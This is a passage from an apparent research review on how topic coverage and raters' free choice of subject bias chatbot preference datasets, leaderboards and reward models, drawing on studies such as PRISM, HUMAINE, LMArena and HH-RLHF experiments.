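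Splitting each age group's data by topic leaves even fewer comparisons per model. Each group supplied roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons. If every group brings up cooking equally often, roughly 140 to 200 of those are about cooking, and each of the 28 models appears in 10 to 14 of them. On a topic with a 1% share, each model would appear less than twice. Most subjects probably have too few comparisons to rank the models separately by age group, even in a study this large.

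HUMAINE's ties suggest a gap that an audit table wouldn't show. Participants declared a tie only 10% of the time when picking an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that safety may be hard to judge in conversations where people talk about whatever they like. Someone who asks two models about football, for example, will usually see nothing that makes one look more ethical than the other.

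If the second explanation is right, HUMAINE has thousands of ratings on safety that mostly come from conversations where safety never came up. The LMArena data gives some support for this explanation. Jung and colleagues found that 6% of all responses to prompts about political and historical disputes took a side, compared with roughly 30% of responses from one model, Kimi K2. The sample is small, and taking a side isn't the same as being unsafe, but the result suggests that models can differ noticeably on sensitive subjects when people raise them.

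Assigning participants conversations in which safety matters would be a direct test. Ties should stay common if the models really are equally safe, but become rarer if the choice of topic is causing them. Petrova and colleagues recommend specialized scenarios of this kind, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

### Comparing ratings with everyday use

A collector needs to know how often people ask about a subject before calling it scarce. The best-known source for ChatGPT is Chatterji and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT*, which found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. A United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, puts programming at 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%.

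OpenAI has since published updated figures in a series called Signals. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) quotes the series' global shares as 28.8% for practical guidance, 28.1% for writing and 7.5% for self-expression, with 62.7% of messages unrelated to work.

These figures understate technical use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) explains that they leave out company accounts and Codex, its coding tool. Other chatbots also attract different users. Coding was the top use of Anthropic's Claude in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026). But Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use of its Claude.ai chat service rose from 35% to 42% of conversations in three months, partly because of new casual users.

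Roy Chowdhury and Garimella bought chat histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which provide an independent check. Personal use made up 55 to 64% of conversations in each country, and work made up about a fifth overall. Health and wellness accounted for 10.1% of conversations in India and 17.3% in Brazil. The participants did paid online tasks and were often students, so office workers' histories would probably contain more work.

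| Subject | In rated or voting-site data | In everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Software and AI | 30% of LMArena prompts | 4% of ChatGPT messages (programming only); 35% of Claude use (coding) |
| Health | 3% of compar:IA labels; 13% of HUMAINE conversations | 10% of ChatGPT conversations in the Indian sample; 17% in the Brazilian one |
| Writing | At most 11% of HUMAINE conversations | 28% of ChatGPT messages |

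The categories don't match exactly, so only large differences mean much. LMArena's share for software and AI is about seven times ChatGPT's share for programming. LMArena's category is broader and the Codex data is missing, but its prompts still look far too technical for a general assistant. For an assistant whose users resemble Claude's, a 30% share might be about right.

Health is scarcer on compar:IA and in the older Chatbot Arena release, where it made up 3 to 4%, than in the usage figures from India and Brazil. Most of the voters live in other countries, but geography probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because HUMAINE's British and American participants also chose health far more often than visitors to the voting sites did.

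The table's figure for writing in HUMAINE is an upper limit. The five task types that Petrova and colleagues report add up to 89.3%, which leaves 10.7% for everything else, including creative writing, help with writing and coding. So writing is clearly scarcer there than in everyday use. A plausible reason is that people usually ask ChatGPT to improve an email or essay they actually need. A participant in a 15-minute study may not have one to hand, and someone on a public voting site may not want to paste theirs in. This suggests that paying a representative group of people won't be enough to reproduce everyday use.

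Private matters may well be scarce on voting sites for the same reason, but the evidence is weaker. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that conversations in which people mainly share feelings, statements or reflections grew to about a fifth of the total in all four countries. One of them read 400 of these and found that nearly all also contained a request. For example, a user in India described a long-distance relationship at length before asking whether the age gap was acceptable there. A person testing two anonymous models is less likely to share that much personal detail.

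Matching broad categories wouldn't be enough to fix these gaps. In OpenAI's scheme, practical guidance covers how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas and health, so a collector could match its 29% share with tutoring alone. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella make a similar point about religion, which has no category of its own in the scheme.

Taking prompts from an archive of real conversations doesn't guarantee an everyday mix of topics either. WildChat, which supplied many of HelpSteer3-Preference's prompts, contains conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free chatbot access. Ma and colleagues examined its 37,845 conversations from Australia. Practical guidance made up 14.7%, about half its global share in Signals, while self-expression made up 16.7%, more than twice its global share there. Self-expression was usually below 10% in 2023 and 2024 but reached 60%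 in June 2025, so the topics a collector gets from WildChat could depend heavily on the months they sample.

### Rare subjects where mistakes are costly

Some subjects rarely come up but matter a great deal when they do. Even a dataset that perfectly matched everyday use would contain too few ratings on these subjects.

Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes in LMArena's history and geopolitics category, which is less than 1% of the site's data. Of these, 162 were about geopolitical conflicts, 88 asked for a value judgment (such as whether Israel or Palestine is right), and 42 were about human rights. The 53 models on the site each answered fewer than two human rights questions on average.

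The team also asked whether voters prefer answers that take a side on such disputes or present several views. Only 81 of the more than 135,000 votes could be used to test this. In most votes on these disputes, both models had presented several views, and some of the remaining votes were ties. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, with a margin of error from 44% to 65%, so voters might clearly prefer either kind of answer or have no preference.

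Questions about local rules and services can be even rarer. Among the Australian conversations in WildChat, 1,288 explicitly involved something Australian. More than a quarter of these were about culture and media, such as sport and festivals, while 43 were about housing, 35 about healthcare and 12 about immigration. The immigration figure is an undercount, since some people must have asked about visas without mentioning Australia. At that rate, 100,000 ratings that matched the archive's mix would include only about 32 on Australian immigration. Bad answers about immigration can do much more harm than bad answers about a comedy festival, because someone could lose their right to stay in the country.

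A collector can allow for this by setting the target share of each topic $t$ in proportion to how often people raise it and how much a mistake costs:

$$q_t \propto u_t \, c_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the target share, $u_t$ the topic's share of everyday use and $c_t$ the harm done by a typical bad answer. If immigration comes up a hundredth as often as recipes but a mistake does a thousand times as much harm, immigration should get ten times as many ratings. This is only a rough guide, since extra ratings help more on some topics than on others. Usage studies can supply $u_t$, but somebody has to choose $c_t$, and a lawyer, a patient and a company worried about bad publicity would choose different values.

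### What the labs don't publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish what their users ask about, but most labs don't publish the topic mix of the preference data they train on. Termignon and colleagues note that companies probably collect large amounts of interaction data in many languages that smaller developers and researchers generally can't use. The voting sites also typically release only part of the data they collect.

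Labs may have filled some of these gaps. A company that knows its volunteers seldom ask about immigration can pay lawyers to write and judge such questions. Labs may also have created new gaps, such as by spending most of their budgets on coding. Usage reports can't show whether either has happened, because a subject's share of conversations doesn't indicate how many of them anyone rated. If a lab published the number of ratings and distinct raters in each cell of its own audit table, outsiders could check for thinly rated and one-sided topics without seeing private prompts.

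## How does free choice of topic distort what is learned from the ratings?

If the people who raise a topic have different tastes from everyone else, the ratings on that topic give a wrong estimate of what the wider population prefers, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the error.

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, A and B. Anyone who asks about end-of-life care sees one blunt answer and one gentle answer. In group A, 80% of people prefer the blunt answer, compared with 10% in group B. But members of A write 90% of the prompts on this topic. Out of 1,000 comparisons, 900 come from A, of which 720 favour the blunt answer, and 100 come from B, of which 10 favour it. The blunt answer therefore wins 73% of the comparisons. If the two groups had supplied equal numbers of ratings, it would have won 45%.

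### What determines the size of the error

The 73% and the 45% are both averages of the two groups' preferences, but with different weights:

$$p^{\text{data}}_t = \sum_g P(g \mid t)\,p_{g,t} \qquad\qquad p^{\text{pop}}_t = \sum_g \pi_g\,p_{g,t}$$

Here $p_{g,t}$ is the share of group $g$ that prefers the blunt answer on topic $t$, $P(g \mid t)$ is the group's share of the ratings on that topic, and $\pi_g$ is its share of the target population. Subtracting the second from the first gives the bias:

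$$p^{\text{data}}_t - p^{\text{pop}}_t = \sum_g \big(P(g \mid t) - \pi_g\big)\,p_{g,t}$$

With only two groups, this becomes

$$\big(P(A \mid t) - \pi_A\big)\,\big(p_{A,t} - p_{B,t}\big) = (0.9 - 0.5)(0.8 - 0.1) = 0.28$$

The bias is the gap in participation multiplied by the gap in taste, so it is zero if either gap is zero. The result is undistorted if groups A and B like the same answers, even when A supplies nearly every rating, or if they raise the topic equally often, even when they disagree completely.

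For most demographic traits, the bias is probably small. Women wrote 59% of PRISM's prompts on gender and LGBTQ+ identity but made up 48% of its participants, a gap of 11 points. If women's preferences differed from other people's by 20 points, the ratings would be off by about 2 points. The bias can be much larger on subjects tied to a place or an identity. If a group with a tenth of the population supplies nearly all the ratings on a subject, the same 20-point difference produces an error of about 18 points.

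Collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't correct the bias. With 100,000 ratings on end-of-life care, the margin of error would be only about 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be 28 points too high for the population.

The error can also grow when developers train a chatbot on these ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% win rate means that the blunt answer scores about 1 point higher than the gentle one. At 45%, it would score 0.2 points lower. Since training pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, it may end up being blunt nearly every time, not 73% of the time. The bias therefore matters most when it changes which answer comes out ahead. In this example, the blunt answer leads whenever A writes more than 57% of the prompts, which is a fairly modest imbalance. If 90% of each group preferred the gentle answer, no imbalance could put the blunt answer ahead.

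The formula assumes that the members of a group who raise a topic have the same tastes as the members who don't, which may be false. Suppose 80% of the A members who ask about end-of-life care prefer the blunt answer, but only 60% of all A members would. The population figure is then 35% instead of 45%, but a site that knew every rater's group and weighted the groups equally would still get 45%. People who ask about end-of-life care may have a dying relative or work in a hospice, and either could affect the kind of answer they want.

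### The prompt as a treatment

In a drug trial, researchers assign the treatment at random because a new drug would look better than it is if doctors gave it mainly to their healthier patients. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the same reasoning to preference data, where the "treatment" is a prompt and its two responses, and the "outcome" is the rater's choice.

Each rater has a potential outcome for every possible treatment, which is the choice that person would make if they saw that prompt and those responses. A site observes only the outcomes for the few treatments each person receives. A member of B who never asks about end-of-life care still has a preference between the blunt and the gentle answer, but the site has no record of it.

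Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw the process as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In simplified form, it contains these links:

$$C \to X \qquad C \to (R, R') \qquad X \to (Y, Y') \qquad (X, Y, Y') \to (R, R') \to L$$

$C$ stands for whatever is relevant about the rater, such as their expertise or goals. $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ are the responses, $R$ and $R'$ are the values the rater privately places on them, and $L$ is the recorded choice. When raters write their own prompts, $C$ is a confounder because it affects both the prompt and the values. Assigning prompts at random removes the effect of $C$ on the prompt.

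Three assumptions together allow a collector to treat the observed win rate as the population's preference. The first, consistency, says that the recorded choice is the one the rater would make for the prompt and responses they saw. The second, unconfoundedness, says that people's potential choices are unrelated to the prompts and responses they receive. The third is overlap, which requires every combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of appearing. If all three hold, then

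$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x; y, y')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid X = x,\, Y = y,\, Y' = y'\big]$$

The left side is the share of the whole population that would choose $y$ over $y'$ if everyone saw prompt $x$. The right side is the share who chose $y$ among the raters who did see it. In the end-of-life care example, the left side is 45% and the right side is 73%. The equation fails because people who like blunt answers are more likely to raise the subject, which violates the second assumption.

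In the example of medical experts who ask niche questions and like jargon, the responses add to the problem because patients ask simpler questions, get simpler answers and so seldom have the chance to reject a technical one. Checking the texts for errors wouldn't reveal this, because unconfoundedness is an assumption about who rates the texts rather than what they contain.

If $C$ is known for each rater, the second assumption only has to hold among raters with the same $C$, but overlap must also hold within each of those groups. As the link between people and topics gets stronger, a site has more need to compare groups on the same topic but less data to do it with.

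Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that these assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Data from several settings might make up for some missing overlap, for example if two sites attracted different kinds of people to the same subject.

### An experiment with two kinds of rater

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wanted to test how a link between people and prompts affects a reward model, so they needed data in which they could vary that link. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with two parts. In one part, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, raters tried to get the model to say something harmful and chose the more harmful response, though the dataset records the less harmful one as preferred. Each aim therefore appears with only one type of prompt.

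Siththaranjan and colleagues had already filled in the missing combinations by adding synthetic labels for which response to a dangerous request is more helpful and which response to an ordinary request is less harmful. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could simulate one group of raters that cares about helpfulness and another that cares about harmlessness, and control how often each group saw the type of prompt it would normally write.

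Six training sets each contained 30,000 comparisons, half from each simulated group. In the first set, 50% of prompts matched the rater's aim, so aim and prompt type were unrelated. The share rose in steps to 100% in the last set, which has the same structure as the original data. The reward models were then tested on new comparisons, some matched and some mismatched. In a mismatched case, for instance, the model has to predict which response to a dangerous request a rater focused on helpfulness would choose.

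All three of their reward models received the rater's aim as an input and used the same text representations from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They differed in how they combined the two:

- The base model feeds the text and the aim together into a single network that produces a score.
- The multihead model first builds a description of the text without knowing the aim, then passes it to one of two scoring networks, one for each aim. This follows the causal diagram, in which the features of a text don't depend on who is judging it.
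- The adversarial model adds a further network that tries to guess the aim from that description. Training rewards the description for making the guess difficult, which discourages the model from relying on clues about the type of prompt.

The table shows how often the models predicted the right choice. Guessing would give 50%.

| Prompts matching the rater's aim in training | Base, mismatched cases | Multihead, mismatched cases | Adversarial, mismatched cases | Adversarial, matched cases |
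|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When the link between raters' priorities and their topics was total, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases. The two causal designs did slightly worse than the base model. The training data contained no example of a helpfulness-focused rater judging a dangerous request, so even a better design had no data from which to learn how such raters judge those requests.

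A small amount of overlap helped the adversarial model much more than the base model. When a tenth of the training comparisons were mismatched, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases rose from 53.5% to 58.9%, over half of the improvement it got from removing the link entirely. The base model gained only one point from the same data. The adversarial model's advantage was largest, at 4.6 points, when 80% of prompts matched, so the design of the reward model matters most when the link is strong but not total.

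The last column of the table implies that the usual check on a reward model, testing it on held-out comparisons from the collected data, would give the highest score when the data is most flawed. If every prompt in the collected data matches the rater's aim, every test case does too, and the adversarial model scores 68.4%. If only half the prompts match, the test includes mismatched cases, and the model scores about 65%.

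The experiment uses simulated aims rather than demographic groups, and fills the gaps with synthetic judgments. It is also a fairly extreme test, because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict on dangerous requests, while women and men, or nurses and cooks, probably agree much more often. But the task is harder on real sites in one respect, because the models in the experiment were always given the rater's aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real aims are hidden, and suggest inferring them from people's stated reasons, demographics or past conversations. An ordinary reward model has no input for the rater, so it can't learn that two groups want different answers to the same prompt, and instead averages their preferences in the proportions found in the data.

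### Rankings of models

Free choice of topic can also distort leaderboards, even if every group has the same tastes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons on recipes and 40% on programming, whoever the rater is. In a group that asks about recipes 80% of the time and programming 20%, it wins 56% overall. In a group with the opposite habits, it wins 44%. The first group seems to like the model more, even though the two groups would agree on every comparison.

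More generally, the win rate of model $m$ in group $g$ is

$$W_{m,g} = \sum_t P(t \mid g)\,w_{m,g,t}$$

where $P(t \mid g)$ is how often the group raises topic $t$, and $w_{m,g,t}$ is the model's win rate on that topic among that group's members. Two groups' results can differ because they ask about different things, because they judge the same things differently, or both.

In their second case study, Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to ask whether different people prefer different models. They warn that differences between models are "confounded by interactions of topic prevalence and model aptitude". For example, they write, men might ask more about aliens, and GPT-4 might know little about them.

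As a precaution, they used only opening prompts from the 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of open, values and controversy conversations. They turned the scores into wins and losses between pairs of models, counting a difference of up to 5 points as a tie. To rank the 21 models, they used a procedure that starts from any model and repeatedly picks a challenger at random. It switches to the challenger with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's final score is the share of time the procedure spends on it in the long run.

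The models' rankings depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked highly on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The same people held all three types of conversation, in equal numbers, so differences between groups of raters can't explain the change. This is good evidence that subject matter affects rankings.

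Refusals may be part of the reason. In a separate regression across all the models, refusals scored about 9 points lower on the 100-point scale than other responses of similar length and format. If a model refuses contested questions more often than recipe requests, it will lose more points when people raise contested subjects. However, refusals and the other features that Kirk and colleagues tested explain only 6% of the variation in scores, and they didn't test whether refusals account for the differences between conversation types.

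Rankings also varied by region, but these results are harder to interpret. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. People in these regions may like different answers, or they may have raised subjects that suited different models. Giving everyone the same number of controversy conversations doesn't rule out differences in subject, since Americans might discuss abortion while people elsewhere discuss local politics.

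Chance is a third explanation. The full sample provides about 168 comparisons for each pair of models, while a random sample of 100 people provides about 14. When the team repeatedly drew samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could rank first. A change of several places in a regional ranking may therefore be due to chance.

The direct way to separate topic from taste is to compare groups on the same topic. Kirk and colleagues compared men's and women's average scores for each model on each of the 22 topics, but this leaves few responses in each comparison. PRISM has about 30,000 rated opening responses, and roughly 70% of them belong to a topic. Spread over 21 models and 22 topics, that is about 45 responses for each combination, or just over 20 from each gender. On wars, the smallest topic, each model has only about 15 responses in total. The team advises caution because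 many combinations contain few people.

Kirk and colleagues met the same difficulty in a third case study, on what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew random groups of 100 people, let each group pick the model with its highest average score, then looked at how other participants had rated that model. Groups drawn from only one part of the population, such as men, tended to pick models that served other people less well. The men may have wanted different answers, or they may have held different conversations and picked a model that was good at those. Kirk and colleagues state that the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The differences HUMAINE found between age groups are ambiguous in the same way.

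### Comparing whole datasets

Differences between datasets are even harder to explain than differences within one. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's ranking with one they calculated the same way from Chatbot Arena votes, using the 14 models in both datasets. They used the same number of comparisons for every pair of models, so the results don't depend on how often each pair was originally compared. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while some open models, including Zephyr, did better.

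The team suggests several possible reasons. Arena visitors often brought programming questions and other tasks, whereas PRISM steered people towards discussing values and controversial topics. PRISM's participants were also more diverse, and they were paid, which may have given them different incentives. Another difference is that PRISM told its models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so a model that does well by writing long, thorough answers would lose that advantage.

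Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, looked at which traits people reward in a response, such as politeness or formality. For each of 40 traits, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which of two responses showed more of it, or that the trait didn't distinguish them. The researchers then checked how often people had preferred the response with more of the trait. Their main measure, strength, combines two quantities:

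$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times r$$

Here $a$ is how often the response with more of the trait won, leaving out ties, and $r$ is the share of comparisons in which the trait distinguished the responses. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 0 means the trait doesn't predict which response people preferred. For instance, the more polite response won about 63% of the time in PRISM, and politeness distinguished the responses in 58% of comparisons, so its strength is 0.15.

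They applied this to PRISM, to Chatbot Arena votes from summer 2024, and to MultiPref, a dataset in which hired experts and non-experts judged prompts from existing collections. The table converts some of their results into approximate win rates.

| The response that … | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more polite | 51% | 71% | 63% |
| uses more formal language | 53% | 62% | 65% |
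| includes more ethical considerations | 49% | 66% | 64% |
| refuses to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% |

Politeness and ethical considerations had almost no effect on which response won on Chatbot Arena, but they clearly helped responses win in the other two datasets. Refusals nearly always lost on Chatbot Arena but won slightly more often than not in MultiPref. Training a separate reward model on each dataset could lead to noticeably different chatbots.

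People may care more about politeness when they discuss values than when they discuss code, but the datasets can't isolate the effect of topic because they also differ in people and tasks. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's dataset of attempts to provoke harmful replies, and refusing is often the best response to those. People who choose to spend time on Chatbot Arena may also care less about politeness on any subject. Findeis and colleagues warn that the same raters might reward different traits in different contexts, and that a trait can correlate with people's choices without causing them.

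A study's instructions can also affect how often two responses differ in a given trait. One response had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons but only 20% of PRISM's. Findeis and colleagues attribute such gaps to the datasets' different topics. PRISM's 50-word limit probably matters too, because a 50-word answer has little to format.

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same prompts and responses, which allows a cleaner comparison between them. Both groups preferred longer answers, with a strength of about 0.31 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. That difference of about 0.06 is smaller than the variation across the three datasets, where the strength of this preference ranges from 0.16 to 0.34. This suggests that something other than raters' expertise causes most of the variation between datasets, but it doesn't rule out other differences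 between the raters, such as age or interest in technology.

The judgments about traits also contain some error. When two members of the team labelled 101 comparisons by hand, they agreed on which response was more polite whenever both thought the question applied, but they agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether it applied. This error probably doesn't explain the difference between a 51% and a 71% win rate, but small differences in the table shouldn't be taken seriously.

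### Should the people who ask count for more?

One could reasonably object to calling the 73% figure biased, because the people who ask end-of-life questions are mostly the ones who will receive the answers. If A continues to write 90% of those questions, a chatbot that always gives the blunt answer will please the person asking 73% of the time, while one that follows the population figure will always give the gentle answer and please them only 27% of the time. On this view, people who never ask about a subject have no claim to decide how a chatbot discusses it, and correcting the data to match the population would make the product worse.

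The objection is right if the target distribution is future use of the product and the raters resemble its future users. The same reasoning applies to leaderboards. A software company choosing a model for its programmers may learn more from LMArena's technical crowd than from a census-matched panel that seldom asks about code. Neither ranking is wrong, since each measures the preferences of different people on a different mix of topics.

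Preference data often doesn't meet the second condition. The raters may be volunteers on a comparison site or paid participants in a study, while the users are customers of a different service. In the example, the blunt answer is the better choice only if A writes more than 57% of the *users'* prompts. If A writes 90% of the prompts on the rating site but only half of those in the product, the blunt answer will disappoint most of the people who receive it.

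Past use can also poorly predict future use, because people may avoid a subject if the answers are bad. Suppose members of B try asking about end-of-life care, dislike the blunt replies and stop. A's share of the prompts rises from 90% to 95%, and the blunt answer's win rate rises from 73% to 76.5%. Satisfaction appears to improve because dissatisfied people have left. The same applies to people who rarely use chatbots, such as the lower-class participants in Bassignana and colleagues' survey. If developers count only those who ask, they could keep building a product that suits its first users.

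Even with stable users, someone has to decide whether to count prompts or people. Groups A and B are the same size, so A can write 90% of the prompts only if its average member writes nine times as many as B's. The 73% figure weights every prompt equally, while the 45% figure weights every person equally. A company that wants to maximize satisfaction per conversation might prefer the first, and a public service with a duty to treat citizens equally might prefer the second. A chatbot's answers also affect people who didn't ask the question, such as a patient whose daughter asks how to discuss hospice care.

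Often, neither figure leads to a good answer for everyone. If the chatbot could tell which group a user belonged to, it could give blunt answers to A and gentle ones to B. This would please the person asking 81% of the time when A writes 90% of the prompts, and 85% of the time when the groups ask equally often. Either way, this beats any single policy. PRISM gives an idea of how common such disagreement is about whole models. In its US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it was one of the options.

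A reward model can make some of these distinctions from the prompt alone. If members of B mention their faith or write in a gentler tone, the model may learn to score gentle answers higher for prompts like theirs, even without data on who wrote them. The 73% figure would then apply only to prompts that could have come from either group. But the text doesn't always contain enough clues. When Neplenbroek and colleagues used a large model to guess traits such as age and religion from PRISM conversations, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

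One group's taste can also spread to subjects that another group raises, because a single reward model scores everything. The objection assumes this doesn't happen. Suppose B writes 90% of the prompts about bereavement, and the groups have the same preferences as before. Only 17% of the people asking about bereavement then want a blunt answer. But the site has 10,000 ratings on end-of-life care and 100 on bereavement. If the reward model treats the two as one subject, it learns from the combined data, in which the blunt answer wins 72% of the time. It will then favour blunt answers for grieving people, most of whom don't want them. Matching the data to the people who ask doesn't prevent this, because the data already matches them on both subjects.

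A reward model that distinguished between subjects could avoid the mistake, since even 100 ratings are enough to show that raters prefer the gentle answer on bereavement. How far preferences on one subject carry over to others therefore depends on how well reward models distinguish subjects, which none of these studies measured for real groups of people. The HH-RLHF experiment gives some reason for concern, because the reward models could barely predict what either simulated group would choose on the other group's type of prompt. The traits that Findeis and colleagues measured suggest which preferences could carry over. A reward model trained only on Chatbot Arena votes would be unlikely to learn to favour polite answers, and a developer might use it to score replies to people who are ill or grieving.

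## How well does a reward model judge subjects it has rarely seen?

If a reward model has trained on almost no ratings of answers about tenancy law, its scores for those answers depend on what raters liked on other subjects. Some of those preferences should carry over, because an answer that ignores the question or gets the facts wrong is bad on any subject. But the model can't learn from those ratings how the standards for a good answer differ in tenancy law.

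If the subject merely added a fixed amount to every response's score, it would cancel out of each comparison, and a reward model could learn from recipes everything it needed for law. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that real preferences rarely work this way. In simplified form, their formula for how concise a summary or a story should be is

$$r(x,y) = -(z_y - \gamma_x)^2$$

Here $z_y$ is how concise the response is, and $\gamma_x$ is the ideal conciseness for that type of writing. The score falls as a response gets further from the ideal in either direction.

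Suppose conciseness runs from 0 to 10, and the ideal is 8 for a summary and 3 for a story. Given one response at 7 and another at 4, the 7 is the better summary and the 4 is the better story. A reward model trained only on summaries would pick the wrong story. If the responses are at 3 and 0, the 3 is better either way, because rambling is bad in both. The two ideals lead to opposite choices only when the midpoint between the responses falls between 3 and 8. A reward model can therefore appear reliable on a new subject if the test mostly pairs decent answers with terrible ones.

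### When two good qualities usually appear together

Even a quality that matters on every subject is hard to learn if it nearly always appears alongside another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that questions about work tend to get formal answers. If most of the formal answers in a dataset are about work, the data has little evidence of whether people want formality on other subjects.

They tested the general problem on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities, including truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the "true" reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to decide which response won each comparison. They then built training sets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. One test used new examples with the same correlation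 as the training data, and the other used examples with a negative correlation, where more truthful responses tended to follow instructions less well.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy when the correlation is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed, so the usual test on held-out data would again miss most of the loss in accuracy. The second test is harder to begin with, probably because each response is better on one of the two qualities, which leaves their overall scores closer. But the gap between the tests grew from 4.8 points to 9.8. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so ordinary data is close to the third row.

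The experiment changed the mix of qualities in the responses rather than the subject, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a reward model loses on a subject such as tenancy law. More data could also fix the shortage it tested. Even when truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.9, some responses are truthful but ignore instructions, and with enough of them a reward model could separate the two qualities. But in the most extreme version of the HH-RLHF experiment, the combinations needed for the test never appeared in training.

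### Training on one dataset and testing on another

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether a large model can learn well from a smaller model's labels, known as weak-to-strong generalization. It uses three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For comparison, it also reports results for large reward models trained on the datasets' original labels, and those results measure transfer more directly. The table shows the helpfulness results for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

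| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Some datasets are harder to predict than others, so scores should be compared within each column. On Anthropic Helpful, which is one half of HH-RLHF, the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 was right 61% of the time, compared with 73% for one trained on Anthropic's own data and 50% for guessing. More training data didn't make up for a mismatched source. Anthropic Helpful has over six times as many training comparisons as HelpSteer3, but the reward model trained on it scored 12 points lower on HelpSteer3's test than the one trained on HelpSteer3.

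Across all six datasets and two families of models, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points. Using a smaller model's labels instead of the original ones lowered it by only about another 1.2 points. Le and colleagues cut this extra loss to 0.2 points by penalizing the model for moving too far from its pretrained internal representations, but they couldn't remove the 5.2-point loss that way. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, also concludes that accuracy can fall when the subject, difficulty or format changes.

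Le and colleagues warn that their datasets differ in several ways at once. The preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful record people's choices, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. A reward model that has learned to compare long, detailed answers might struggle with short ones, even on the same subjects.

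### Is it the subject or the style?

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, kept the subject fixed and varied the style the user wanted. They started with prompts about chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each, differing in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each best answered by a different one of these responses. For example, the short, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while the longer, casual one suits a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop.

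Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models on the benchmark, which has 1,097 sets of four responses. The best model was right in 69.97% of pairwise comparisons. When the models had to pick the right response out of all four, the best result was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Small changes of wording also affected the scores. The model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four responses in the same order for three paraphrases of a prompt only 58% of the time.

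These results are discouraging for rarely rated subjects, because the prompts in RMGAP give strong hints about the style the user wants, while someone asking about a bereavement seldom asks for a gentle answer. However, the benchmark doesn't show how reward models handle unfamiliar subjects, and its right answers come from language models rather than users. Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the items by hand, but people might not always agree with the intended choice.

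In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested changes of wording and subject separately. They trained two types of reward model on UltraFeedback. The standard type adds a scoring layer to a language model, while the "implicit" type calculates a score from the probability the language model assigns to the response. The standard type usually did better on paraphrased or translated responses. On maths and code, which were new subjects, the implicit type did about as well or better. A developer who tested only paraphrases could therefore choose the wrong type for a new subject.

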